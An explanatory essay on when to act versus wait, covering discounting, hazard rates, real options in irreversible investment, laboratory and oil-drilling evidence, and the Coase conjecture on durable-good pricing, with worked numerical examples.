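# When to Act Now and When to Wait for Something Better

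## What waiting buys and what it costs

Economists, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists all study the timing of decisions. An agent, meaning anyone or anything that makes choices, can often defer an action. *Deferral* means not acting now while keeping the chance to act later. Firms defer investments, animals defer breeding, and people defer purchases, dental appointments and retirement. Waiting usually has both benefits and drawbacks, and most of the theory is about how to weigh them.

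Someone who wants a new computer in December 2026 can buy it this month or wait until next year. Waiting probably won't save money this winter, though buyers of electronics often expect it to. Gangwar reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) that the market research firm IDC expects PC prices to rise 15.7% in 2027, with relief only in the second half of 2028. The main reason is that orders for AI data centers have tied up about half of the available memory chips. IDC advises buying now, while some laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory still sell for under 500 dollars.

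Waiting a few weeks might still bring a discount. In October, IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) raised the possibility that overstocked sellers would run promotions, though not enough to return prices to the previous year's level. The 15.7% is also an average, and part of it may be because cheap models are disappearing, rather than because each machine costs more. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) describes manufacturers concentrating on expensive models to protect their margins.

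Waiting can bring a computer buyer more than a lower price. The buyer may learn, for instance, that a new employer supplies a laptop. Next year's model may be better. For a very long calculation, a fast machine bought later may even finish before a slow one bought today. After a programming course, the buyer can do more with the same machine, and after a month's thought they may have a better plan for what to buy and how to use it.

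People who wait to replace a laptop go without the new one in the meantime. If it would be worth 30 dollars a month more to them than the old one, waiting a year gives up 360 dollars of use, far more than the 78.50 dollars that a 15.7% rise adds to a 500-dollar laptop. The *cost of delay* is the return an agent gives up per unit of time by not having acted yet. The chance may also vanish, because the offer sells out or the old machine fails the night before a deadline. People also often prefer to have good things sooner.

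### The basic terms

The *reward* is what the agent gets by acting, measured when the agent collects it. For the computer buyer, it is what the machine is worth to them minus its price. The *discount factor* is the weight an agent gives to a reward one period later. With a factor of 0.95 per year, 100 dollars next year count as much as 95 dollars today. The *discount rate* is how fast that weight falls. At a rate of 0.05 per period, the weight after t periods is e^(−0.05t), which is about 0.95 after one period, 0.61 after ten and 0.37 after twenty. Discounting at a constant rate is called exponential discounting.

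The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the opportunity, or the agent, disappears. A laptop offer with a hazard rate of 0.05 per week has a 95% chance of lasting one week and a 61% chance of lasting ten. These figures match the discount weights in the last paragraph. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) define the hazard rate as the rate at which the logarithm of s(t) falls, where s(t) is the chance that an agent survives until time t. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, then s(t) = e^(−λt). An agent who cares only about the average outcome should multiply each future reward by the chance of surviving to collect it, so a known, constant hazard has the same effect as exponential discounting. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), the reward disappears instead of the agent, but the formula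 is the same.

The *horizon* is how far ahead the agent counts rewards. It may end on a fixed date, as for a tenant who ignores everything after the lease ends on 30 June, or move forward with time, as for a manager who always looks four quarters ahead. Exponential discounting has an effective horizon rather than a sharp cut-off. At a rate of 0.05, a reward 100 periods away keeps less than 1% of its weight. According to *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, every horizon is too short for some task.

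An agent is *time-consistent* if it later still wants to carry out the plan it made. Many people are not time-consistent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but 30 days later take the 100 dollars that day over 110 dollars the next.

A *stopping rule* is a rule for deciding, from what the agent has seen so far, whether to act now or wait. One example is "Buy the first laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory that costs under 500 dollars." "Buy on the day when the price is lowest for the year" doesn't qualify, because nobody can know on that day that the price won't fall further.

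### The two-rates rule

The simplest general rule for when to act is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates meet. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) argue in *Why wait?* that timing problems in evolution, economics, psychology and machine learning share this rule.

The derivation is short. Let R(t) be the reward from acting at time t, and let G(t) be the discount weight, which equals 1 today and falls from there. The value today of acting at time t is the reward times the weight:

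V(t) = R(t) × G(t)

The agent wants the t that makes V largest. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln V = ln R + ln G, and the slope of a logarithm is a proportional growth rate. Write g for the rate at which the reward grows and r for the discount rate, the rate at which G falls. Then

growth rate of V = g − r

Waiting raises the value while g is above r and lowers it while g is below r, so the best time to act is when g falls below r. If g falls below r more than once, each crossing is a local peak in value, and the agent has to compare the peaks directly. A computer buyer could be in this position, because there may be promotions soon and cheaper memory in late 2028.

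Choosing between buying the computer this month and buying it next year is easy, though. Suppose the machine is worth 1,500 dollars to the buyer in either year. Buying at 500 dollars leaves a gain of 1,000 dollars, and buying after a 15.7% price rise leaves about 920. The reward is shrinking, so g is negative, and waiting loses money even for someone who doesn't discount. Waiting could be worthwhile only if it brought a better machine or some other gain.

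Suppose a reward grows by one unit every period and the discount rate is 0.05 per period. After t periods the reward is t, so one more unit is proportional growth of 1/t, which falls as t rises. This growth rate equals the discount rate at t = 20, so under the rule, the best time to take the reward is after 20 periods.

| Period of collection | Reward | Growth rate of reward | Discount weight | Value today |
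|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.78 | 3.89 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.61 | 6.07 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.067 | 0.47 | 7.09 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.37 | 7.36 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.040 | 0.29 | 7.16 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.033 | 0.22 | 6.69 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.14 | 5.41 |

The peak is rather flat. Acting five periods too early or too late loses less than 4% of the value, so in a case like this the agent needs only a rough idea of the two rates. Acting as early as period 5, however, loses almost half of the value.

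The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two given dates, the usual form of the question in laboratory experiments. At this discount rate, waiting five periods is worthwhile only if the reward grows by more than 28.4%. Between periods 15 and 20 it grows by a third, so the agent should wait. Between periods 20 and 25 it grows by a quarter, so the agent should collect at period 20. The agent is time-consistent even though its answer changes, because at period 5 it would already have ranked period 20 above period 25, and at period 20 it does what it planned.

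If the reward instead grows exponentially at a constant rate of 0.07 per period and the discount rate stays at 0.05, the value of waiting t periods is proportional to e^(0.02t). It is 2.7 times the starting value after 50 periods and 7.4 times after 100, and it keeps rising because the growth rate always exceeds the discount rate. Tannira and Bettencourt note that an agent that starts out waiting under these conditions waits forever. It collects nothing, although it would have collected something by stopping at any date. This is the clearest example of *infinite deferral*, a pattern in which each postponement looks at least as good as acting, so the agent never acts. If the growth rate were 0.03, the agent should collect at once, and if it were exactly 0.05, all dates would be equally good.

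The same arithmetic applies to unpleasant things, with the signs reversed. If something gets worse more slowly than the discount rate, it looks less bad the further off it is, so an agent who only compares rates will postpone it forever. Tannira and Bettencourt give runaway debt as the familiar example. But dread can make it better to get a painful event over with. This happens when the unpleasantness of each period of waiting, as a fraction of the event's own unpleasantness, exceeds the discount rate. Some people do choose a larger electric shock now over a smaller one later.

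### Where the discount rate comes from

The agent's options for dealing with r depend on where r comes from. Tannira and Bettencourt distinguish three origins. One is plain impatience, which many psychologists and economists assume without explaining.

They consider hazard the most important of the three. The agent may die or fall ill, the surroundings may change, or the reward may spoil. Fedus and colleagues illustrate hazard with a stranger who offers someone a million dollars now, or 1.1 million if they wait until tomorrow. Many people would take the million. That is the right choice for someone who cares only about the average amount, even if they aren't impatient, whenever the chance that the stranger won't return is above about 9%.

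The remaining reason a later reward can be worth less is that the standard for measuring its value changes. If prices rise by 2% a year, 100 dollars in ten years will buy only what 82 dollars buy today. In biology the standard is the size of the population. A child born later into a growing population makes up a smaller share of it, so late births count for less in evolutionary terms even if no one dies in the meantime. In Tannira and Bettencourt's calculation for a human-like population growing by about 1.8% a year, a given percentage increase in fertility raises evolutionary fitness most at about age 26.4, slightly before fertility itself peaks at 27.2.

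These components add up to the discount rate. An agent with an impatience of 0.01, a hazard of 0.02 and inflation of 0.02 per year has a discount rate of 0.05, and the rule gives the same result for an agent whose 0.05 comes entirely from impatience. But the impatient agent could gain by learning patience, while the first agent would do better with insurance or a safer place to keep its savings. If the first agent can't control the danger, acting early is the right response.

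Death alone cannot account for how impatient people and animals seem. Mortality predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than the ones that researchers measure. Tannira and Bettencourt suspect that much of the gap lies on the reward side. Only the difference g − r affects the choice, so to an outside observer a slowly growing reward looks the same as a steep discount. Food spoils and money earns interest, and a person with one fixed discount rate would therefore seem more impatient about food. This seems plausible to me as an explanation of some of the gap, but

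 the paper rests on worked examples and not on new measurements, and its authors call for experiments that vary the growth of rewards separately from the hazards. The equivalence also carries a practical warning: a risk of spoilage can go into g or into r, but an agent who enters it in both will act too early.

In the decision to retire, both rates change with age. Tannira and Bettencourt treat the wage a person has reached as the reward. It grows quickly in early working life and then levels off, so g falls, while the yearly risk of death, which serves as r, rises. The two rates are equal between ages 62 and 67, close to when Americans retire, and later for people with more education, whose wages level off later. The fit is loose, however, because Tannira and Bettencourt had to set the risk of death at 65 to about 0.7% a year, when life tables put it between 1% and 1.6%. They suggest that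 mortality also varies with wages and education.

All these examples assume that the paths of the reward and the discount weight are known in advance and set from outside. An experimenter can arrange that in a laboratory, but a firm deciding whether to build a factory doesn't know what the factory will be worth next year, so being able to decide later has a value of its own, the *option value*. The paths can also change when people respond to them. If the profit on a tonne of ore grew faster than the discount rate, every mine owner would wait, and if it grew more slowly, they would all sell at once and the price would collapse. In the economist Harold Hotelling's model of such a market, the profit per tonne ends up rising at exactly the discount rate, so owners have no reason to prefer one date to another. The discount rate can shift too, when an agent gives extra weight to whatever happens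 today. The next sections drop these assumptions, starting with the known future.

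## Waiting because the future is uncertain

A firm that waits a year before building a factory can see how the market develops and drop the plan if the news is bad. If it builds now and the news is bad, it can't get the money back.

Economists compare this firm to the holder of a *call option*, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. The factory corresponds to the share, and the building cost to the fixed price. A firm that builds loses the chance to decide later, just as an investor who uses the option gets the share but no longer has the option. Economists call such opportunities *real options*.

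Business schools usually teach managers to invest whenever a project's *net present value* is positive, which means that its discounted income exceeds its discounted cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) argues that this rule fails when a firm can't undo an investment but can postpone it. Investing now gives up the option to wait, and the firm should count the value of that option as part of the cost.

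### The widget factory

In Pindyck's example, a firm can instantly build a factory that costs 800 dollars and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 100 dollars this year. Next year the price will either rise to 150 dollars or fall to 50, with equal probability, and stay there forever. The interest rate is 10%.

At 10% interest, an endless yearly income that starts next year is worth ten times the yearly amount today. The average future price is 100 dollars, so if the firm builds now, it gets 100 dollars this year plus later income worth 1,000 dollars. Subtracting the cost gives

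100 + 1,000 − 800 = 300

If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price rises. It will then pay 800 dollars next year, or 727 dollars in today's money, for an income worth 1,500 dollars today. If the price falls, the factory will be worth only 550 dollars next year, and the firm won't build it. Waiting is therefore worth

0.5 × (1,500 − 727) + 0.5 × 0 = 386

Building now would make a profit, but waiting is worth 86 dollars more, and this difference is the option value. Pindyck gets the same answer by adding up the costs of building now. The firm pays 800 dollars and gives up the opportunity to build later, which is worth 386 dollars, so the total cost is 1,186 dollars for a factory worth 1,100. If the firm had to build now or never, it would have no such opportunity to give up and should build.

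By waiting, the firm loses the 100 dollars from this year's widget but saves 73 dollars by paying for the factory a year later. It also avoids a 50% chance of owning a factory worth 227 dollars less than it cost, in today's money. Avoiding that risk is worth about 114 dollars, which brings the net gain from waiting to 86 dollars. Without it, waiting would lose money.

The size of the possible good news doesn't affect the choice here. If the price might rise to 200 dollars instead of 150, both plans gain 250 dollars, because the firm would own the factory in that case under either plan. Worse bad news, however, makes waiting more attractive. The table gives the values for several changes to the example, each made separately.

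| Change to the example | Build now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 386 | Wait |
| The good price is 200 instead of 150 | 550 | 636 | Wait |
| The bad price is 25 instead of 50 | 175 | 386 | Wait |
| The factory costs 600 instead of 800 | 500 | 477 | Build |
| The chance of a rise is 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 700 | 695 | Build |

Pindyck calculates when the firm should build now rather than wait. If the factory costs I dollars, building now is worth 1,100 − I and waiting is worth 750 − 0.455 × I. The two are equal when the factory costs 642 dollars. If it costs less, the firm should build at once, because a price fall would do too little damage to justify losing a year's income. If the cost stays at 800 dollars and the chance of a price rise is q, building now is worth 1,000q − 200 and waiting is worth 773q, so the firm should build at once if q is above 0.88.

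Waiting can be better even if the firm doesn't dislike risk. Suppose the firm could sell its future widgets in advance at the expected price of 100 dollars. That would remove all the risk, but building now would still be worth 300 dollars, and waiting would still be better.

### A value that keeps moving

In the widget example, all the uncertainty disappears after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solve the harder problem in which some uncertainty always remains. One of their examples is a government considering a canal through the Everglades. The canal would permanently damage the wetland, but the government could reverse a decision to wait at any time.

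In their basic model, a firm can pay a fixed cost I whenever it likes and receive a project worth V. The firm knows what V is today, but V changes in a random way that mathematicians call *geometric Brownian motion*:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Over a short time dt, the project's value grows by a fraction α dt on average. The term σV dz adds a random rise or fall. The volatility σ measures how large these random movements are, so with σ = 0.2, the value after a year is typically about 20% above or below what average growth alone would give.

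Let μ be the yearly return that investors require from a project with this much risk. The owner of a finished project gets this return partly as growth in V and partly as income. A firm that is still waiting benefits from the growth but gets none of the income. Its cost of delay, as a fraction of V per year, is therefore

δ = μ − α

For an apartment building, δ is the yearly rent after expenses divided by the value of the building.

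The next step is to find F(V), the value of the opportunity to invest. Pindyck combines the opportunity with a bet against the project, and chooses the size of the bet so that small movements in V cancel out. The combination carries no risk, so it must earn the riskless interest rate r. This leads to the equation

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

where F′ and F″ are the first and second derivatives of F. The method requires a traded asset whose price moves with V, such as oil for an oil well. A firm that can't find one can still derive an equation of the same form, but it has to choose a discount rate of its own to replace r.

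Many functions satisfy this equation. Three boundary conditions pick out the right one and also determine V*, the value at which the firm should invest:

- F(0) = 0. Under geometric Brownian motion, a project that has become worthless stays worthless, so the opportunity is worthless too.
- F(V*) = V* − I. When the firm invests, it exchanges the opportunity for the project and pays the cost.
- F′(V*) = 1. The curve F(V) has to meet the line V − I without a kink, because if there were a kink, the firm could do better by investing at a different value.

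The solution has the form F(V) = aV^β, where a is a constant. Substituting it into the equation gives

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}

The second boundary condition then becomes aV*^β = V* − I, and the third becomes βaV*^(β−1) = 1. Dividing one by the other leaves V*/β = V* − I, so

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

This is a stopping rule in which the firm waits while V is below V* and invests the first time V reaches it. Whenever delay has a cost, β is greater than 1, so V* is greater than I.

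The next table uses an interest rate of 0.04 and a volatility of 0.2. Its last column gives the threshold for a project that grows at the steady rate r − δ without uncertainty.

| Cost of delay δ | β | V*/I | V*/I without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 3.56 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.41 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1.19 | 6.4 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 1.00 | infinite | infinite |

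With a cost of delay (δ) of 0.04, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel found the same threshold under assumptions they call "surprisingly reasonable". Uncertainty explains only part of the high thresholds further down. At δ = 0.01, even a firm that knew the future would wait until the project was worth four times its cost, because under the two-rates rule the gain V − I grows faster than the discount rate until then. Uncertainty raises the threshold from 4 to 6.4.

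More volatility raises both the threshold and the value of the opportunity. At a cost of delay of 0.04, increasing σ from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 2 to about 2.8 times the cost. A firm in a more uncertain market can therefore be worth more while investing less. In the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict, oil companies paid more than ever for land that might contain oil but spent less on developing it. Pindyck thinks this effect explains their behavior.

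Pindyck concludes that higher interest rates raise the threshold for investing, while McDonald and Siegel conclude that they lower it. The conclusions differ because the analyses hold different things constant. If the interest rate doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 and the cost of delay stays at 0.04, the threshold rises from 2 to 2.8 times the project's cost, because postponing the payment saves more interest. If the project's growth rate stays the same instead, the cost of delay also rises to 0.08, and the threshold falls to 1.6 times the project's cost.

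### When delay costs nothing

At a cost of delay of zero, β equals 1 and the threshold is infinite. The firm never invests, however good the project is.

Suppose a project costs 100 dollars and is worth 1,000 today. Its value grows on average at the firm's discount rate, so its discounted value is 1,000 dollars whichever year the firm invests. The cost stays at 100 dollars, so at 4% interest its present value falls the longer the firm waits. Investing now is worth 900 dollars. Committing today to invest in ten years is worth 933, in fifty years 986, and in a hundred years 998. Waiting longer is always worth more, so the firm defers forever. This would be true even if the project were worth a million dollars, because the firm would still save by paying the 100 dollars later.

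The same result is well known in finance for call options on shares that pay no dividends. The whole return on such a share comes from its rising price, and the option holder benefits from that rise without having paid for the share yet, so it never makes sense to exercise the option before its last day. But an ordinary call option has a last day, and its holder can sell it before then. The firm in the model has an opportunity that never expires, and if it also can't sell the opportunity, the firm gains nothing by holding on to it forever.

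Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, describe the choice of a threshold as a trade-off between a larger gain and a later one. If the project is worth V₀ today and the firm waits until it is worth V₁, the average discount factor on the gain is (V₀/V₁)^β. The plan is therefore worth

(V₀/V₁)^β × (V₁ − I)

If a project costs 100 dollars and is worth 100 today, a firm can plan to invest once the project's value reaches some threshold. With β = 2, thresholds of 150, 200 and 300 dollars make the plan worth 22, 25 and 22 dollars, and the best threshold is 200. With β = 1, the same thresholds make it worth 33, 50 and 67 dollars, a threshold of 1,000 makes it worth 90, and a threshold of 10,000 makes it worth 99. In this case, doubling the threshold halves the discount factor but more than doubles the gain from investing, so there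 is no best threshold.

A firm that never invests may still have made the right choice. With a cost of delay of 0.04 and r equal to μ, V doesn't trend up or down on average. A project that starts out worth exactly its cost then has only a 50% chance of ever being worth twice as much. Half of the firms that start with such a project and follow the best rule will never invest, because their projects never become good enough. If the cost of delay is zero, the firm turns down every project.

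Even a small risk of losing the opportunity can greatly lower the threshold for investing. McDonald and Siegel consider an innovator whose product may suddenly become worthless because someone else brings out a better one. Here too, a constant hazard rate works like a higher discount rate. If the value grows on average at the discount rate of 0.04 until the better product appears, a hazard rate of 0.01 per year lowers the threshold from infinity to 7.3 times the cost, and a hazard rate of 0.05 lowers it to 2.5 times.

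### When the case for waiting weakens

McDonald and Siegel point out that waiting has value only if the firm can't always recover the cost of its investment. In the widget example, suppose the firm could resell the factory next year for the full 800 dollars if the widget price fell. Building now would then be worth 414 dollars, more than the 386 from waiting. Waiting would be better if the resale price were below 740 dollars, a loss of only about 8% of the cost.

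Few firms could resell on such terms. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel. When demand for steel falls, other steel companies don't want the plant either. Cars and computers have more uses, but even nearly new ones sell for much less than they cost.

Firms can sometimes choose how reversible their investments are. *Climate Investment Irreversibility* (2026) examines this choice with data on companies' suppliers, joint ventures and research partnerships around the world. A carbon price makes clean technology more profitable, but a later government may abolish the price. The study finds that carbon pricing leads companies to make irreversible climate investments only where policy is less uncertain, for example in politically stable countries. Elsewhere, it mainly encourages investments that companies can undo. Pindyck suggested in 1990 that a stable and credible policy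 might encourage investment more than tax incentives or lower interest rates.

Waiting also helps only if the firm learns something while it waits. If the widget firm could learn the new price only by making widgets, it would know no more next year than it does now, and waiting would be worth 273 dollars, 27 less than building at once. The firm should then be willing to pay up to 86 dollars for a small trial that would reveal the price before it had to decide whether to build the factory.

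Drug research is an important real case, since a company can't find out whether a drug works without running trials. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, argue that uncertainty can therefore encourage research. In their model, a firm spends money over time to finish a project with a known payoff, but the remaining cost is uncertain, and the firm can stop at any point. If only spending reveals the cost and the firm doesn't discount, it should start whenever the expected cost is below

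(1 + ½σ²) × payoff

At σ = 0.4, the firm should start even if it expects the project to cost up to 8% more than the payoff, because it can quit if the early results are bad and will finish cheaply if they are good. If the cost changes on its own, for example because of wages or material prices, uncertainty is instead a reason to wait. A firm that doesn't discount the future then never invests, because it can wait for the cost to fall towards zero.

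American investment data fit this account. Crouzet and Eberly find that private investment in equipment and buildings follows the ups and downs of the economy more closely than research and development does, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.45 in quarterly data since 1950. Research spending also rose as a share of output in several recessions, when uncertainty is usually high. This evidence is only indirect. Research may instead be steadier because it's expensive to adjust, or because firms give up less production by doing it when business is slow.

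Firms can also learn from each other, as when an oil company learns about its own land from a neighbour's well. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* studies extra wells on land where companies already hold the drilling rights. There, one company's drilling affects the value of its neighbours' opportunities only through the information it reveals. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others drill first, but if they all wait, none of them learns anything.

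Often, though, a firm that waits risks losing the opportunity to a competitor. If the chance of a rival taking over the widget market within the year were more than 22%, the firm should build now. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) analyzes competition among several investors for one project when only the first to invest gets anything. Each investor knows their own cost, but knows only that the others' costs lie between 50 and 80. With one of the paper's settings, an investor with a cost of 50 and no rivals should wait until the project is worth 90. That threshold falls to at most 60 with two rivals and at most 53 with nine. As the number of rivals grows, the best threshold approaches the investor's own cost, so the old advice to invest as soon as a project is profitable becomes nearly correct.

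They tested this with 72 students, who played ten rounds alone and then 25 in groups of three. Each student watched a line showing the project's changing value and pressed a key to invest. Playing alone, they invested at a median value of about 80 or 87, depending on how the value moved. With rivals, the median was 66 or 67. The investor with the lowest cost won the project about 80% of the time.

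Property developers seem to respond to competitors in a similar way. *Irreversible Investment, Real Options, and Competition* examines 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. A typical increase in volatility (one standard deviation) reduced the probability that a developer would start building by 13%, as much as a 9% fall in prices would have. But developers with many potential competitors nearby didn't delay when the risk was specific to their own project.

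### How well people time their investments

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, tested the basic model, without rivals, in the laboratory. Participants watched a project's value move at random and chose when to pay a fixed cost to take it. The project could disappear at any moment, which gave them a reason not to wait too long. According to the working-paper version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, 69 people played 80 rounds each.

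The researchers varied how long it was worth waiting. The best threshold for investing was about 1.5 times the cost in one of the medium settings and about 1.8 times in the highest. When the best threshold was low, people invested close to it on average. In the medium and high settings they invested too early, but they did wait for higher values when the best threshold was higher, and by the last 20 rounds they were close to it. They responded too weakly to differences in volatility and in the hazard rate. A simple learning model fits their behaviour. People reliably waited longer after they had invested too early and seen the value climb. Missing a project had a stronger effect on average, but the effect varied much more from person to person.

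Good timing after dozens of practice rounds may not carry over to decisions that people make once or twice in their lives. Even in the laboratory, people sometimes wait too long. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) let people choose between options of uncertain value either at once or after gathering more information. Participants gathered too much information when it was costly and too little when it was cheap. These mistakes cost them 10% to 25% of what they could have earned. In both experiments, people adjusted too little to the costs and benefits of waiting.

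Oil companies do better. Drilling a well is expensive and irreversible, and the price of oil keeps changing whether or not a company drills, so the industry fits the model well. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2014) compared drilling in Texas with the expected volatility of oil prices. When volatility changed, companies adjusted their drilling by about as much as would be optimal under the theory, and ignoring volatility would have cost them a significant amount of money. Volatility forecasts taken from the prices of oil options explained the companies' decisions better than past price movements did, which suggests that the companies were looking ahead.

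The fracking boom has since changed the industry, but uncertainty still reduces drilling. Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, counted the rigs drilling for oil in the United States each week from 2012 onwards. With weekly data, they could separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the oil price using weaker assumptions than the usual monthly figures require. Their result supports the direction of the effect, whereas Kellogg also tested whether its size was right.

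## Waiting for a lower price

The price of a new games console may well depend on when people buy it, because the manufacturer can see that customers are holding back and react, whereas the price of oil doesn't depend on when one company drills. The two-rates rule still applies to each buyer, but the seller controls how fast the buyer's reward grows.

A *durable good* is one that people buy once and use for a long time, so they can choose when to buy it. The economist Ronald Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, argued that even a seller without competitors may be unable to charge a high price for such a good. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, retell his example of a single owner of all the land in the United States. The argument has five steps:

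1. The owner works out the most profitable price, called the monopoly price, and sells land to everyone who will pay it.
2. Those buyers leave the market. The people who remain won't pay the first price, but many would pay more than it costs the owner to sell to them, so the owner gains by cutting the price.
3. The same is true after the second sale and after every later one, so the price keeps falling towards cost.
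4. Buyers foresee this. Many who would have paid the first price wait for a lower one.
5. If the owner can cut the price quickly, waiting costs buyers almost nothing, and nobody will pay much more than cost. The owner has to start near cost, and all the land sells at once.

This is the *Coase conjecture*. The owner has no rivals today but competes with the lower prices that the same owner will charge later.

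### A two-period example

Suppose a seller can make a good at no cost and has two periods to sell it. Each buyer wants one unit, and the buyers' values for it are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The buyers and the seller all have a discount factor of 0.9 per period.

If the seller can commit to charging 50 in both periods, everyone with a value above 50 buys at once, because the price will be no lower later. Half of the potential buyers pay 50, so the profit per potential buyer is 25.

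A seller who can't commit will choose the second price when the time comes. Suppose everyone with a value above v₁ has bought in the first period. The remaining values run from 0 to v₁, and the most profitable price is then v₁/2. Buyers know this in advance, so the buyer whose value is exactly v₁ must be indifferent between paying the first price, p₁, and waiting:

v₁ − p₁ = 0.9 × (v₁ − v₁/2)

This gives p₁ = 0.55v₁. The seller's profit per potential buyer, counting both periods, is

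0.55v₁ × (100 − v₁)/100 + 0.9 × (v₁/2)²/100 = 0.55v₁ − 0.00325v₁²

which is largest at v₁ = 0.55/0.0065, or about 84.6. The first price is therefore 46.5 and the second 42.3. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the seller opened at 50 and the buyers didn't expect a price cut.

| | First price | Second price | Buy in period 1 | Buy in period 2 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller commits to 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0% | 25.0 |
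| Seller can't commit | 46.5 | 42.3 | 15% | 42% | 23.3 |
| Buyers don't foresee the cut | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25% | 30.6 |

Because buyers expect the seller to cut the price, the seller earns 7% less than with a fixed price, and the buyers' average gain rises from 12.5 to 15.1. If buyers didn't expect the cut, the seller would earn more by being free to make it.

The two-rates rule explains who waits. With a discount factor of 0.9, a buyer should wait if the gain from buying grows by more than 11.1% between the periods. Someone who values the good at 60 waits because the gain rises by 31%, from 13.5 to 17.7, but someone who values it at 90 buys at once because the gain rises by less than 10%. The same price cut raises the gain by a smaller percentage for people who value the good more, so they buy first.

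The seller discounts at a constant rate but still won't want to stick to the plan of charging 50 in both periods. By the second period, the customers willing to pay the most have already bought, so a lower price is more profitable. A planner can therefore want to abandon a plan even if their preferences never change.

### When prices can change quickly

The seller's loss is small with two periods, but it grows when there is no last period and the seller can keep cutting the price. If buyers look only at the current price when deciding whether to accept, the market remaining after each sale is a smaller copy of the original, so the seller cuts the price by the same proportion every time.

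Let d be the discount factor per period. Each time, the seller leaves a fraction g of the remaining buyers unserved and charges a fraction k of the value of the least eager buyer who accepts. That buyer is indifferent between buying now and next period if

1 − k = d × (1 − kg)

and the seller can't gain by selling faster or slower if

g = 1/(2 − dg)

The solution is g = 1/(1 + s) and k = s, where s = √(1 − d). The opening price is 100 × s/(1 + s), and the profit per potential buyer is half that. In the next table, the discount factor stays at 0.9 per year, while how often the seller can change the price varies.

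| Price changes | Opening price | Profit | Time until half have bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 24.0 | 12.0 | 2 years |
| Monthly | 8.6 | 4.3 | 7 months |
| Weekly | 4.3 | 2.2 | 15 weeks |
| Daily | 1.7 | 0.8 | 41 days |
| Hourly | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8 days |

As the time between price changes shrinks to nothing, so do the price, the profit and the delay.

McAfee and Wiseman credit the economists Jeremy Bulow and Nancy Stokey with the first formal proofs of the conjecture, in the early 1980s. Stokey had already shown in 1979 that a seller who can fully commit to future prices should charge the ordinary monopoly price in every period. No schedule of falling prices earns more, at least when buyers and seller discount the future at the same rate. In the example, 25 is therefore the most any seller can earn.

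Later proofs distinguish two cases. In the *gap case*, even the least eager buyer values the good at more than it costs to make. Once few buyers remain, the seller does best to charge what the least eager one will pay and sell to all of them. This sets the last price, and the earlier prices can be worked out backwards from it. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole in 1985, and Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson in 1986, showed that this almost always leaves only one equilibrium, meaning one set of plans in which neither side gains by changing its own. The number of price offers also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how quickly they follow each other. If offers come every second, the sale is over within seconds, and the opening price is close to the least eager buyer's value. Coase said the price would be close to cost, but that buyer's value may be well above cost.

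*Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2026) gives an example with buyer values from 50 to 400 and no production cost. A seller with full commitment would charge 200 and earn 114 on average. Without commitment, the opening price is 169 at a discount factor of 0.65, 122 at 0.8 and 81 at 0.95. The corresponding profits are 87, 76 and 59, approaching 50 as the discount factor approaches 1.

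In the *no-gap case*, some buyers value the good at barely more than its cost, as in the table above. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved that the conjecture holds there too if buyers respond only to the current price. But in 1989 Ausubel and Deneckere found other equilibria, in which buyers also respond to the seller's past behavior. The seller lowers the price slowly, because buyers would take any faster cut as a sign that the price was about to collapse and would stop buying until it did. The threat of that collapse can keep the seller's profit at almost any level up to the full monopoly profit. So in the no-gap case, a buyer can't tell from the proofs whether waiting will bring a low price soon.

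### How sellers avoid the price cuts

One solution, which Bulow proposed, is to rent the good out instead of selling it. Someone who rents a machine for a year is back in the market the next year, so the seller faces the same customers and has no reason to lower the rent.

But renting may fail if the seller recognizes each customer. *Dynamic Pricing in Bilateral Relationships* (Buehler, Epper and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using a model by Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole. A customer who accepts a high rent reveals that they value the product highly, so the seller will charge them the high rent from then on. Patient customers therefore refuse it, and in a long relationship the seller charges the low rent until near the end.

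A seller can also promise to refund early buyers the difference if the price later falls. In the two-period example, suppose the seller charges 50 and half of the buyers accept. Cutting the price to 25 would bring in 6.25 per potential buyer from new customers but cost 12.5 in refunds. Smaller cuts also lose money, so buyers can believe the price will stay at 50.

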